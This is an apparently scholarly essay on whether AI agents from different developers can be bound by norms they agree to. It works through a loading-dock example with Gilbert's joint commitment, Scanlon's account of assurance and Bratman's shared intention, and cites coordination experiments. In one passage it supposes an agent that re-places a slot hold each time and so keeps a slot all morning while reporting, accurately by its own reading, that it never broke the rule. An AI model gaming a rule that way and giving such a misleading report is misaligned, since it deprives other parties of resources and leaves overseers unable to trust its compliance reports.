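# Obligations between independently trained AI agents: joint commitment, shared intention and common norms

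## What it means for agents from different developers to be bound by a norm

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a language model, that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions, including sending messages to others. Companies increasingly use such agents to deal with agents built by other companies, in booking systems, markets and chat channels. Some of the resulting exchanges look like agreements, in which one agent proposes a rule and the others accept it. Philosophers who work on social ontology, the study of groups, norms and institutions, have long asked what such an exchange does between people and whether it leaves them owing each other anything. The same question now arises about AI agents, whose messages might create obligations between them or might only make some behaviour more likely.

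### Agents, principals and shared deployments

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. It distinguishes the agent from the agent instance, the model as it runs for one user, with its own history, tools and memory. Two instances of the same model can therefore serve different people and behave differently.

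An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Principals usually set limits as well as goals. For example, the FreightWaves article *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'* describes an agent from the start-up Chain that negotiates rates with trucking companies by email and text. The freight broker sets the price range, and the agent passes the load to an employee if the negotiation goes outside it.

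Agents are *independently trained* when different organisations developed them, with no shared training process intended to make them fit one another. A *shared deployment* is a setting in which agents with different principals act on the same resources or in the same channel. Freight already has an example in Opendock, a company whose software warehouses use to schedule trucks at their loading docks. *What Are the Use Cases for Agentic AI in Warehouse & Yard Operations?* (Edwards, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports that outside agents have been able to book, change and cancel appointments through the software since June 2026. They need only support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The post also says that the system automatically releases a slot when a truck misses its grace period, while people still decide which of two late trailers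 gets a door.

A second case is the use of Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents, on phones. More than 150 organisations supported the standard by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses A2A to let its phone assistant hand tasks to agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to integrate with phone makers' assistants through it. Such a standard specifies how one agent delegates a task and how another accepts it, but not whether the agent that accepted the task then owes its completion to anyone.

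### An invented example: the loading dock

Suppose three agents, each from a different developer, book slots at the same loading dock. One works for the warehouse, which uses some slots for transfers between its own sites. Another works for a carrier that delivers goods, and the third for a retailer whose trucks collect them. The booking software lets an agent hold a slot before confirming it, which prevents anyone else from booking it. After holds pile up, the retailer's agent proposes in a shared channel that nobody hold a slot for more than ten minutes without confirming it, and the other two reply that they agree. The booking software has no such limit.

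The next morning the carrier's agent holds the two o'clock slot for twenty-five minutes while it waits to hear whether a driver has enough legal driving hours left. The retailer's agent finds no free slot, so the retailer's truck goes out a day late.

Calling the exchange in the channel an "agreement" implies that these systems can make one, which is disputed. For now, the word refers only to a proposal and two replies.

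*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) distinguishes two situations. In one, agents meet on the open internet through ad hoc channels, with no shared norms and no way to resolve disputes. In the other, a platform specifies how they interact and penalises bad conduct. The dock example falls between the two, because the platform has some rules and the agents have added one of their own. Such additions are likely to be common if *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) is right that agents trained in the general rules of society will still need norms specific to a group or task.

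### Four senses of "bound"

Whether the carrier's agent was bound to release the slot after ten minutes depends on which of at least four meanings of "bound" we use.

The agent may have been *disposed to comply*. Training and instructions give an agent tendencies, and a tendency to drop unconfirmed holds after ten minutes would be visible in the booking logs. Calling the agent bound in this sense is a prediction about how it will behave. If its developer ships a new version overnight and the tendency disappears, the prediction turns out false, but that alone gives nobody grounds for complaint.

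The warehouse could instead *penalise the agent for not complying*. Its software might cancel the hold, much as Opendock's releases a no-show's slot, or charge the carrier forty euros for every overrun. This works on any agent that takes such penalties into account, whether or not it accepted the rule in the channel. But a charge does not by itself make an overrun a breach. A carrier that thinks a long hold is worth forty euros can pay and owe nothing further, like a driver who pays to stay longer in a car park.

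An agent can also *have a reason to comply*. Idle holds slow the whole dock down, including for the carrier, and if one agent overruns, others may start to do the same. These are reasons to release the slot even if there is no penalty and the agent tends to do otherwise. But other reasons can outweigh them. If the driver's hours mattered more that morning, the carrier's agent did what it had most reason to do, and the retailer was just unlucky.

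Finally, the agent may *owe compliance to someone*, which gives the retailer grounds for complaint. Permission shows how this differs from a tendency or a fee. If the carrier's agent had asked at minute nine to keep the slot for another fifteen minutes, and the retailer's agent had agreed, the retailer could no longer complain. The warehouse, whose agent had not answered, still could. The carrier's agent would have the same tendencies as before, and the hold would still slow the dock. Any fee would also still apply, unless whoever runs it had made an exception for permission.

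The main question is whether agents from different developers can be bound in this sense, by owing each other something. A dock manager might reply that it doesn't matter, because a dock needs free slots and a well-chosen fee will free them. This reply has merit, but a fee needs somebody who controls the software and who foresaw the conduct worth charging for, and in a channel between firms there may be nobody like that. An obligation would also settle some things that a fee leaves open, such as who may excuse an overrun and who has to make up for it. These are reasons to want agents to have obligations to each other, but they aren't evidence that agents can have them.

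### Norms, claims and standing

A *rule* is a formulated instruction. "No unconfirmed hold over ten minutes" is a rule once it is written down, even if everyone ignores it. A *norm* is a standard of conduct that members of a group treat as one they ought to meet, whether or not it is written down. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes two ways for artificial agents to acquire norms. In the prescriptive approach, someone outside imposes them as formal obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In the emergent approach, they develop from mutual expectation as agents observe and imitate each other and respond to feedback. The ten-minute norm fits neither description well, because the parties adopted it themselves in one exchange. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert tries to explain this kind of adoption with *joint commitment*, a commitment that parties create together and that none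 of them can rescind alone.

If the norm gives rise to obligations, they are *directed*: one party owes them to another. The standard analysis of this relation comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who published it in 1913. Hohfeld paired each claim with a duty. Write $r$ for the retailer's side, $c$ for the carrier's side and $\varphi$ for releasing the slot in time. Then

$$\text{Claim}(r, c, \varphi) \iff \text{Duty}(c, r, \varphi).$$

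The retailer has a claim against the carrier exactly when the carrier has a duty to the retailer, because claim and duty are one relation described from its two ends. Hohfeld was writing about law, but philosophers use the pairing for obligations of every kind. On the simplest reading of the dock agreement each of the three parties owes the ten-minute limit to each of the other two, which makes six duties. That is why the retailer's permission removed one complaint and left the warehouse's standing. (The letters stand for "sides" because it is a further question whether the debtor is the agent or the firm behind it.)

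*Standing* is what entitles a party to demand an action, to rebuke someone for omitting it, or to release someone from it. An agent may be able to send a demand without having the standing to make it. Suppose another carrier's agent can read the channel but took no part in the exchange. It can see the overrun and post "release the slot", and it may even have lost a slot itself, but it has no standing under the agreement to demand anything, because nobody promised it anything.

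A *legal* obligation exists because a legal system recognises it, and a court can order a remedy. AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues point out, so a legal duty to release the slot would fall on the carrier as a firm. They suggest linking agents to legal identities partly because the link could give evidence that an agent entered a contract on behalf of a particular principal. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* recommends "contracts" for agents that work together on high-value tasks, but these are formal protocols that engineers can analyse for safety and for whether the work will eventually finish, and two agents could follow one exactly without owing each other anything.

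A *moral* obligation needs neither a statute nor anyone's consent. The carrier ought not to block the fire lane or lie about its drivers' hours, and it would owe that even to people who had never heard of the channel. But morality doesn't specify ten minutes rather than twelve, so if the carrier's side has a duty about ten minutes in particular, that duty came from the exchange.

That leaves room for an obligation that *exists only between the parties to an arrangement*, which begins when they adopt it and which they can end together. Bad agreements are the hard case for this idea. If the warehouse's agent and the carrier's agent agree to keep the retailer's trucks out of every morning slot, the agreement is unfair and might well be unlawful, so neither morality nor law need require anyone to keep it. If the warehouse then gives the retailer a morning slot, some philosophers think the carrier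 has a complaint that an outsider would lack, because the warehouse had told the carrier it wouldn't. They conclude that agreements create obligations of their own kind. Others hold that an agreement obligates only through a general moral duty to keep one's word, and that this duty lapses here.

The disagreement affects which software agents can have these obligations. If every such obligation is moral, an agent must be capable of moral duties before it can owe anyone a loading slot. If some obligations rest on the arrangement alone, the agent may only need to be capable of being a party to it, which could require less.

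### Why independent training matters

If the three dock agents were copies of one model with similar instructions, the retailer could learn something about the carrier's agent by testing its own, because copies may share tendencies and interpret words the same way. That inference is weaker between independently trained agents, and several experiments suggest how much weaker.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small two-player game with a shared score. The first player sees a cat or a dog. It can signal by turning a light on or off without changing the score, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal too. It can also end the game for 1 point. A correct guess by the second player adds 10 points, a wrong one subtracts 10, and declining to guess adds half a point. Removing the wall therefore guarantees 5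 points. If the second player guesses from the light, and $p$ is the probability that both players read the light the same way, the average score is $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$, which exceeds 5 only when $p$ is above three quarters. Two strangers with no convention have no better than $p = 1/2$, so they should remove the wall.

Most of the leading models did something else. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, so it did well with a copy of itself. When paired with Gemini, GPT-5.2 took "light on" to mean the dog. In its written reasoning, each model described its own reading as the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5.

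Sharing a model does not guarantee coordination either. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and always turned the light on instead, whichever animal it saw. But different models consistently took the safe option when their prompts included the same plain-language statement of coordination principles.

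In richer tasks the gap is smaller and sometimes absent. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared mixed teams with the average of the same models when each played with copies of itself. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 scored 2.9 percentage points lower on coordination but 2.0 points higher on the basic tasks. A team of three Gemma models of different sizes, all from one developer, scored 1.3 points lower on coordination. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that when models had to match choices without talking, those from the same family coordinated better. By contrast, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found that mixed teams of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game, scored between the two models' own results, though this evidence is preliminary and covers only one pair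 of models. Together, these results suggest that independent training hurts coordination most when success depends on an arbitrary convention that nobody has stated.

The agents at the dock have an advantage over the players with the light because they can talk and have stated their rule. But they stated it in ordinary language. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) notes that this brings back the risk of misreading that older formal languages for software agents were meant to avoid. "Confirm" might mean a click in the booking software or a driver's acceptance of the job. If an agent drops a hold at minute nine and places it again a second later, that might count as one hold or two. An agent that counts two can keep a slot all morning and report, accurately by its own reading, that it has never broken the rule.

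## Joint commitment and the obligations it creates

Even if the three dock agents read the ten-minute limit in the same way, it is unclear whether their exchange in the channel left any of them owing the others anything. Gilbert has worked on the human version of this question since the 1980s. Her theory is a natural place to start because it requires neither a court to enforce what the parties say nor a prior moral tie between them.

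### How people commit themselves together

In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) builds her account up from the decision of a single person. Her example is Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way and then reproaches herself. Sophia has made a mistake, even if she picked the café on a whim, because she had decided on it and hadn't changed her mind. Gilbert calls the result of such a decision a *personal commitment*. It gives Sophia sufficient reason to go to the café, other things being equal, and she can cancel it at any time by changing her mind.

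A joint commitment also comes from the will, but it takes the wills of two or more people, and it applies to them as a unit. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, gives two conditions for the basic case:

1. Each would-be party openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others in a particular way.
2. It is common knowledge among them that they have all done so. (Roughly, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on.)

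Together these are enough to create a joint commitment. When Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and she answers "Yes! Let's", they are jointly committed to dancing together. Before she answers, Bob has only done his part towards making that commitment.

Gilbert explains joint action by joint commitment, so her account would be circular if people could create a joint commitment only by acting jointly. *So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin, 2025), which compares Gilbert with the early twentieth-century philosopher Adolf Reinach, explains how she avoids this. Bob's expression and Lily's are separate acts, and neither presupposes that they already intend something together.

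The parties always commit to do something *as a body*, where "do" covers pursuing a goal, accepting a plan, holding a belief or upholding a rule. This means their separate actions are to imitate, as far as they can, a single agent with that goal or belief. Gilbert doesn't think this creates a new mind. The parties don't need to want the goal individually, either. In her main example, José and Marta are walking to the bank together, although Marta privately plans to start a quarrel halfway and José plans to complain about his knee. Getting to the bank is still their shared goal, because they are jointly committed to it. By the same reasoning, the carrier's agent could be party to the ten-minute rule even if every instruction from its principal favoured long holds.

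The commitment puts the parties under an "ought" that is stronger than an ordinary reason, because inclinations and desires, such as José's wish to go home, can't outweigh it. Gilbert accepts that other considerations may justify breaking a joint commitment, all things considered, but breaking it is still a breach. Since everyone's will went into making the commitment, everyone must take part in cancelling it.

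This is only the default. Two acquaintances who meet on Fifth Avenue may understand that they are walking together for as long as it suits them both, in which case either can stop without asking.

Gilbert's account of social rules has the same structure, with a requirement in place of a goal. Miller quotes her definition of a convention in *Joint Commitment*, his review of her book of the same name. By this definition, a population has a convention of behaving a certain way in a type of situation when its members are jointly committed to accept, as a body, that everyone is to behave that way. Unlike a walk to the bank, which ends on arrival, a rule applies each time the situation comes up until the parties cancel it.

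They can also agree on a way of making further rules. If Jane says to Tom "You decide where we go" and he answers "Okay!", his later decisions commit them both without a new exchange. In the same way, the three agents at the dock could let the warehouse's agent set the limit, and if it then cut the limit from ten minutes to eight, all three would be bound. Gilbert extends the idea to large populations whose members don't know one another, and even to whole political societies. Miller doubts that one notion can cover all these cases, since breaking a law seems a different kind of failure from not carrying out a plan. The doubt is reasonable, but it hardly applies to a rule among three parties who all replied in one channel.

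### The argument for obligations that are not moral

Gilbert claims that joint commitments create directed obligations, and that these are not moral obligations. Put as premises, her argument runs as follows.

1. People who act together, or who have made an agreement, have the standing to demand that the others conform and to rebuke them if they don't.
2. Neither morality, prudence nor personal intention explains this standing, which seems to survive even when the agreement is immoral or coerced.
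3. The parties' joint authorship of the commitment does explain it.
4. So joint commitment grounds directed obligations that are not moral ones.

For Gilbert, "José owes it to Marta to keep walking" and "Marta has the standing to demand that José keep walking" state the same fact. So anyone who grants the standing in the first premise has already granted a directed obligation, and the rest of the argument is about where that obligation comes from. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it can fail because partners lack the standing, because something else explains the standing just as well, or because joint authorship does not explain it.

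### Do partners have this standing?

If José stops halfway on his walk to the bank with Marta, she is in a position to ask what he is doing and tell him to keep going, though it isn't obvious that a bystander is. If he says he is going home, Gilbert thinks Marta may well feel that he should have got her agreement first. Michael Bratman, whose rival theory builds shared intention out of personal intentions, describes a similar case in which two people meet on Fifth Avenue at 65th Street and walk along chatting until one turns off at 59th. He finds it strained to insist that either needs the other's permission to leave.

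Because philosophers each rely on what seems obvious to them, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, in *Normativity in joint action* (2019), put such cases to people with no stake in the debate. They ran six online studies with between 101 and 171 American adults in each. In one, 153 people read about Will, whose car has broken down, and Alexander, a passer-by. Alexander either walks past, helps push for a few seconds, or says "Here, let me help" and pushes for many minutes. In both helping versions he then leaves without a word. Participants rated his obligation to tell Will that he was leaving, from 0 (no obligation at all) to 6 (total obligation). The median rating was 0 when he had walked past, 4 after the brief help and 3.5 after the long help. Ratings of whether he had to help in the first place did not differ between the versions. So people seem to think that pushing the car together created a new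 duty.

The evidence on rebuke was weaker. In the car case, 152 other people rated how acceptable it would be for Will to call out "Hey, where are you going?" The median rose from 1 to 3 when Alexander had helped briefly, but did not rise significantly when he had helped for longer. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar suggest that rebuking a helper looks ungrateful, even from someone who has the standing to do it. They therefore turned to Bratman's walkers, a case that involves no favour. The median rating of the right to call out the person who leaves was 0 when two strangers happened to walk side by side and 1 when they walked together and chatted. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and most people's ratings stayed close to "no right at all".

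Giving notice is also much less than Gilbert requires. Someone who gives notice informs the other party, while someone who needs permission can be refused. In a later experiment with 214 people, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, asked about permission directly. They used the walking case again and added a version in which the two walkers exchange promises. These were the median ratings, from 0 to 6:

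| | Walking separately | Walking and chatting | Also laughing and keeping pace | After exchanging promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are they acting together? | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Must the one who leaves seek permission? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Most people who thought the walkers were acting together did not think that either needed permission to leave. Ratings for permission rose clearly only after a promise. In a follow-up, 192 people read the version with walking and chatting, and their median rating was 5 for giving notice and 1 for seeking permission. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude, against Bratman, that acting together creates obligations of its own, but also, against Gilbert, that the need for permission comes from promising.

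In *Response to Löhr*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) try to answer several objections from the philosopher Guido Löhr. One is that the notice question used "should" while the permission question used "has to", and we don't have to do everything we should do. They therefore put the permission question to 101 new people with "should" in it, and they stand by their conclusion. Löhr also suggested that permission might be required even where the other person must grant it at once, as when a pupil asks to go to the toilet, and that people may overlook so slight a requirement. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar reply that people notice it easily, since a pupil who walks out and explains that permission would have been granted anyway is unlikely to satisfy the teacher.

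The experiments in Michael and Butterfill's *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* went against Gilbert more directly. They used her own story about two hikers, Ned and Olive, who plan to climb to the top of a hill. In the version that tests her theory, both have secretly decided to stop halfway when a third person asks how far they are going, and Olive answers, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." Gilbert thinks the answer is correct because neither hiker could cancel the shared intention alone. The 92 participants in the first experiment mostly disagreed. On a five-point scale, they rated Olive's answer 2.43 on average in this version, compared with 4.56 when nobody had changed their mind and 2.86 when Ned and Olive were hiking separately with no joint plan. Ratings of whether the two had a commitment to reach the top followed a similar pattern, at 2.43, 4.08 and 2.89.

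This counts against Gilbert, though perhaps less than it seems. Olive herself has given up on the summit, so people may have rated her answer lower because it was insincere, but that wouldn't explain why the commitment ratings fell. Ratings of *obligation* did not differ significantly between the versions, even between those where the hikers had a plan and those where they didn't. Michael and Butterfill suspect that the word is too strong for a casual hike. If so, their question about obligation couldn't have detected the kind Gilbert has in mind, even if people do believe in it.

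Miller gives a counterexample that involves no communication. Two strangers, John and Mary, are locked in adjacent hotel rooms. A dispenser in the wall between them will give each a chocolate bar if both insert a key within five minutes, and both know this. They insert their keys. Miller counts this as a joint action, yet if a fly had distracted John, Mary would have been annoyed but would have had no right to complain. Gilbert's definition implies that John and Mary weren't acting together, since they never expressed any readiness to each other. This position is consistent, but it makes the first premise true partly by restricting what counts as acting together.

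So the premise looks doubtful for casual joint action, at least if standing includes the power to refuse to let someone leave. It is much more plausible for explicit agreements, which Gilbert also treats as joint commitments, and the dock exchange is much more like an agreement than like a stroll. Even so, the median for walkers who had exchanged promises was only 3 out of 6.

### Could morality explain it?

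Prudence and personal intention are fairly easy to rule out. Reaching the bank before it closes may be in José's interest, but that gives Marta no authority over him. His intention to get there doesn't either, because he can drop it as freely as Sophia can drop hers about the café.

Morality is a much more serious candidate. The best-known proposal is T. M. Scanlon's, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Suppose one person deliberately leads another to expect that she will do something unless he agrees otherwise. She knows he wants this assurance, intends to give it, and has good reason to think she has succeeded. They both know all this, and each knows that the other knows it. Under Scanlon's principle, she must then do it unless he consents to her not doing it or there is some special justification. Her duty rests on a general moral principle against inviting people's trust in this way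 and then letting them down, so it doesn't depend on any social practice of promising.

Scanlon's principle fits the dock example well if we imagine people in place of the agents. The retailer wanted assurance that unconfirmed holds would end after ten minutes, and the carrier said "agreed" to give it that assurance. So the carrier owes it to the retailer to keep to the limit unless the retailer releases it. Both the debt and the power of release seem to exist here without any joint commitment.

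Gilbert objects that a moral requirement would not give the retailer the right kind of standing to complain. As Salice and Massin put it, when somebody violates a general moral requirement, everyone has the same standing to complain, if anyone does. But the retailer has a standing that is lacking in the other carrier, which only read the channel.

The objection seems too quick. Morality includes duties to particular people, such as those of parents to their children, and Scanlon's principle singles out the person who received the assurance by making the duty depend on that person's consent. Gilbert can still fairly ask why the power to excuse someone from a duty should also give a person the authority to demand that it be performed, but her own theory has to answer a very similar question.

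Gilbert's reply about expectation is better. She points out that agreements usually lead people to expect performance and rely on it, but that this expectation and reliance are not part of what an agreement is. Suppose the carrier has agreed to six earlier rules at this dock and broken all of them. When it agrees to a seventh, nobody is assured that it will comply, and it has no good reason to think that anyone is. On Scanlon's principle as stated, it would then owe nothing. That can't be right, because a record of broken agreements shouldn't free anyone from the next one.

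*Immoral agreements* are supposed to settle the matter, since morality can't require anyone to do wrong. A defender of Scanlon would say that the pact between the warehouse and the carrier to shut the retailer out of the mornings creates no obligation. Gilbert would say that the carrier has the standing to demand that the warehouse keep to the pact, but she adds that the carrier shouldn't make the demand and the warehouse shouldn't give in to it. In her sense, someone with standing is in a position to make a demand but may not be justified in making it.

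Gomez-Lavin and Rachar tested a case of this kind with 101 people. In one version, two men are breaking into a cash machine when the one holding the bag suddenly walks out. In the other, a faulty machine sprays banknotes at two people waiting in line, and one of them leaves. Participants' median rating of the leaver's duty to say "I'm leaving" was 5 for the robbers and 0 for the people in line, although they thought both pairs were behaving badly. This is the best evidence that people recognise obligations between partners in wrongdoing.

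But Gomez-Lavin and Rachar caution that the question was about giving notice. Gilbert needs the bagman to have owed it to his partner to carry on with the robbery, and people might well deny that. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar also mention that participants may have been reacting to a betrayal of trust, an explanation that a defender of Scanlon could readily accept.

*Coerced agreements* are a harder problem for Gilbert's position. She holds that the rights that come with an agreement don't depend on the circumstances in which people made it. Yet she also says that a robber with a gun who shouts "Give me your money!" presumably lacks the standing to demand it. If the robber instead forces his victim to agree to bring the money the next day, and that counts as an agreement, then on Gilbert's theory he has the standing to demand the money and to rebuke his victim if he doesn't bring it.

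Gilbert can reply that this standing is worth very little, since the victim has no moral duty to pay and the robber does wrong if he insists. She can add that we say the victim agreed under duress, which would be odd if there had been no agreement. I find it easier to believe that there was an agreement but that it gave the robber no standing. None of the six studies from 2019 included a coerced joint action, so they provide no evidence on whether most people would say the same.

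The case against a moral explanation is therefore stronger for some agreements than for others. Scanlon's principle explains ordinary agreements well but has trouble with promises made by people known to break them. Immoral agreements favour Gilbert's theory only for those who already share her judgement about them, and coerced agreements seem to count against it.

### Why would making it together mean owing it?

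Gilbert holds that explaining why José and Marta ought to do something does not yet explain why each owes it to the other. To explain the second, she borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that to demand something with standing is to demand it as in some sense one's own. Marta and José made the commitment together, and so together determined what the two of them ought to do. If he stops and she demands that he continue, she is demanding an action that she helped determine, and Gilbert thinks this gives her the standing to call him to order.

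Miller questions how expressions of readiness can create a joint commitment. Someone who tells me he is ready to commit himself to an action has told me about his state but is not yet committed, and Miller asks why two such announcements should achieve what one could not. Gilbert answers that expressions of readiness create a joint commitment just as a decision creates a personal one. Sophia is committed to her lunch once she decides on it, and Bob and Lily are jointly committed once they have both expressed readiness. Miller prefers to say that any rights and obligations come from the agreement itself, which makes joint commitment look unnecessary. But one can also ask why two people saying "I agree" should achieve what one could not, so his proposal does not seem to solve the puzzle.

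The step from authorship to debt looks weaker to me. Sophia is the sole author of her commitment to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, and she doesn't owe the lunch to anyone. (One could say that she owes it to herself, but a debt that the debtor can cancel at will isn't much of a debt.) So authorship alone isn't enough to create a debt. In the joint case, José also can't cancel without Marta, and the reason given is that they made the commitment together. But some things that take two people to make, such as a conversation, can be ended by either one.

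Gilbert would say that José can stop walking, but that this breaks the commitment without ending it. This is the right answer for her to give, but it relies on the difference between breaking a commitment and cancelling it, which is close to what joint authorship was meant to explain. One may accept the difference and still feel that nobody has said where it comes from.

Reinach thought that a promise by its nature gives one person a claim and the other an obligation, and that nothing deeper explains this. Salice and Massin suggest that progress lies in taking this view seriously. They agree with Gilbert that the obligations are directed and not moral, but they reject her explanation in terms of joint commitment, partly because of cases like this one. Laura tells her flatmate Sam, who is doing the dishes, "I promise to go for a run at 5 pm." Sam says nothing and carries on. Laura still seems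 to have bound herself to him, so he may remind her of the promise if she is at home at five. But Sam hasn't expressed readiness for anything, so on Gilbert's theory there is no joint commitment and therefore no promise. Gilbert does insist that a promise needs acceptance, though the acceptance need not be verbal.

Gilbert suspects that joint commitment may be the only source of directed obligations that are not moral. If Salice and Massin are right about Laura, there are other sources, though joint commitment could still be one of them. Gilbert's conclusion is best read in this weaker way, as a possible account of what agreements create. Her argument for it relies on a step that some philosophers find self-evident and others think is missing.

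The disagreement makes little difference to an ordinary agreement between people. Gilbert, Scanlon and Reinach would all say that a human carrier who agreed to the ten-minute rule owed it to the retailer to follow that rule. They differ on what a party must be like to owe anything. For Scanlon, it must be subject to moral principles; for Gilbert, it must have a will whose readiness it can express; and for Reinach, it must be able to make a promise.

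### The dock rule as a joint commitment

We can say what the three agents would have to do and know for the ten-minute rule to be a joint commitment, without yet deciding whether software can meet Gilbert's conditions.

- **Each must express readiness to uphold the rule with the other two.** "I will release my holds after ten minutes" is not enough. Three messages like that would announce three personal plans, and each agent could drop its own plan without wronging anyone.
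- **All three must do so.** Until the last reply arrives there is no three-way commitment. If the carrier's agent overran while the warehouse's agent had still not answered, it broke no rule among the three.
- **The expressions must be out in the open.** Each agent must know that all three messages have been sent and read, and know that the others know this. A shared channel makes that easier. A private reply to the retailer's agent would not do.
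- **They must be expressing readiness for the same commitment.** Agents that count holds differently may not have committed themselves to one rule at all.
- **There must be no understanding that any of them may leave at will.** If the proposal had said "let's try this for as long as it suits everyone", any of them could stop without asking.

The retailer's agent could therefore demand at minute eleven that the carrier's agent release the two o'clock slot, and rebuke it afterwards if it didn't. So could the warehouse's agent, even though the warehouse lost nothing, because the standing to do so comes from having made the rule, not from being harmed by the breach. The carrier's agent could demand the same of them.

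The parties could also demand more of each other than the rule literally states, because each is committed to acting so that their combined actions uphold it. In Gilbert's example, someone who accepts a promise to phone and then takes the phone off the hook has wronged the person who made the promise. Likewise, if the warehouse's agent switched on a check that delayed every confirmation by fifteen minutes, the carrier's agent could object, even though the warehouse had not held any slot too long.

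For Gilbert, the three agents jointly make one commitment rather than taking on six separate duties, so permission works differently. The retailer's agent can waive its right by deciding not to enforce it, but it keeps the right for as long as the commitment lasts. All three agents would have to agree to lift the limit for that hold, unless they had an understanding that whichever agent is waiting for the slot may excuse the delay. Developers who want one agent's permission to be enough should have their agents say so when they adopt the rule.

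The experiments bear on practice when an agent leaves the arrangement. Suppose the carrier's agent posts on Tuesday that it will no longer follow the ten-minute rule, then holds a slot for twenty-five minutes on Wednesday. On Gilbert's account, the hold is a breach because the other two never agreed to end the rule. If the dock rule is more like the walk down Fifth Avenue, the carrier's agent owed them only the day's notice it gave. Löhr doubts that something counts as a duty if one can end it by announcing that one is leaving. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar answer that a duty to spare one's partners a serious loss is a real duty, and that a timely warning can sometimes fulfil it. Here, the retailer could have used the day's warning to book its truck into another slot.

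## Shared intention with and without obligation

Gilbert treats obligation as part of what acting together is. Bratman thinks people can paint a house or play a string quartet together without owing each other anything, and that their intentions are enough to explain how they do it. If he is right, AI agents from different developers could share an intention and cooperate well without having any claims on one another.

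### Bratman's conditions

*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman 2022) starts from how one person plans. If someone plans to visit his sister in Boston next month, he has to look for a flight, can ignore tickets to Paris, and can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. Rationality also requires him to work out the means in time, keep his plans consistent with one another, and not keep reopening the question without new information. For Bratman, an *intention* is an element of such a plan.

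A shared intention is then a set of such intentions in different people, connected in the right way. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a commentary on Bratman's 2014 book, goes through the conditions one at a time. Write $J$ for the joint activity, say travelling to Boston together. Slightly simplified, the conditions for two parties are:

1. **Intention.** Each intends that they $J$. Each also intends that they do so by way of both parties' intentions, by responding to one another, and by detailed plans that mesh, meaning that both sets of plans can succeed together.
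2. **Belief.** Each believes that they will $J$ in this way if both intentions persist, and that the two intentions depend on each other.
3. **Interdependence.** The intentions really do depend on each other. Each persists, other things equal, if and only if the other does.
4. **Common knowledge.** All of this is common knowledge between them, as far as real agents can have such knowledge.
5. **Mutual responsiveness.** When they act, each adjusts to what the other intends and does, in ways that keep $J$ on track.

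Conditions 1 to 4 are enough for a shared intention. The parties act together when that intention leads them to $J$ in the way condition 5 describes. Bratman avoids circularity by reading "travel together" in condition 1 broadly enough to cover two people who merely happen to be on the same plane.

The intention condition is elaborate because simpler versions would include cases that aren't shared intention. Someone who plans to get a companion to Boston by throwing him into the boot of the car intends that they both go, but not by way of the companion's intention. The requirement that plans mesh excludes another kind of case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates with two people who both intend to paint the house, one green all over and the other purple all over.

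If each traveller knows that the other will continue as long as she does, she can be fairly confident that the trip will happen if she goes on intending it. This interdependence answers the objection that neither can intend the trip they make together, since people can seemingly intend only what they can settle, and neither can settle what the other does.

Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so there may be other ways of sharing an intention. Ludwig thinks the intention condition may be enough by itself. He imagines a group in a high-stakes situation whose members have little confidence that they will succeed or that the others will persist. If each still intends the joint activity by way of the others' intentions, and they succeed, it is hard to deny that they did it together intentionally.

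### Bratman's "two faces" reply

None of the five conditions is an obligation. The pressure they put on each party comes from that party's own plan. Suppose one traveller knows that the other can't board without help with the luggage. She intends that they both travel, so she ought to help, and if she doesn't, she fails to take the means to her own end. Anyone who knows what she intends, including her companion, can point this out. She can escape the criticism by giving up the trip.

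Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, argues that Bratman's and Gilbert's theories have much the same practical implications for people who act together. Under both, they should find ways to work with each other, help where needed and persist through difficulty. The main difference he sees is that anyone can end a shared intention of Bratman's kind by ceasing to hold their own part of it, whereas a joint commitment ends only when the parties fulfil it or agree to end it. Bratman's theory also gives the parties no special standing to make demands of each other or rebuke each other.

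Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to each other, because they have given assurances, invited reliance or exchanged promises. He denies that sharing an intention is enough to create an obligation. If it were, people would be obligated to each other even when they walk together for a moment or torture someone together, and a person would be obligated to a partner who had coerced or deceived them. Obligations would also bind admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended self-interest, who say at the start that there are to be none. Bratman thinks such people could still play in a string quartet. The cellist keeps time with the viola because she intends that they play the piece by way of meshing plans, and this explains the coordination whether or not she has any obligation to the violist.

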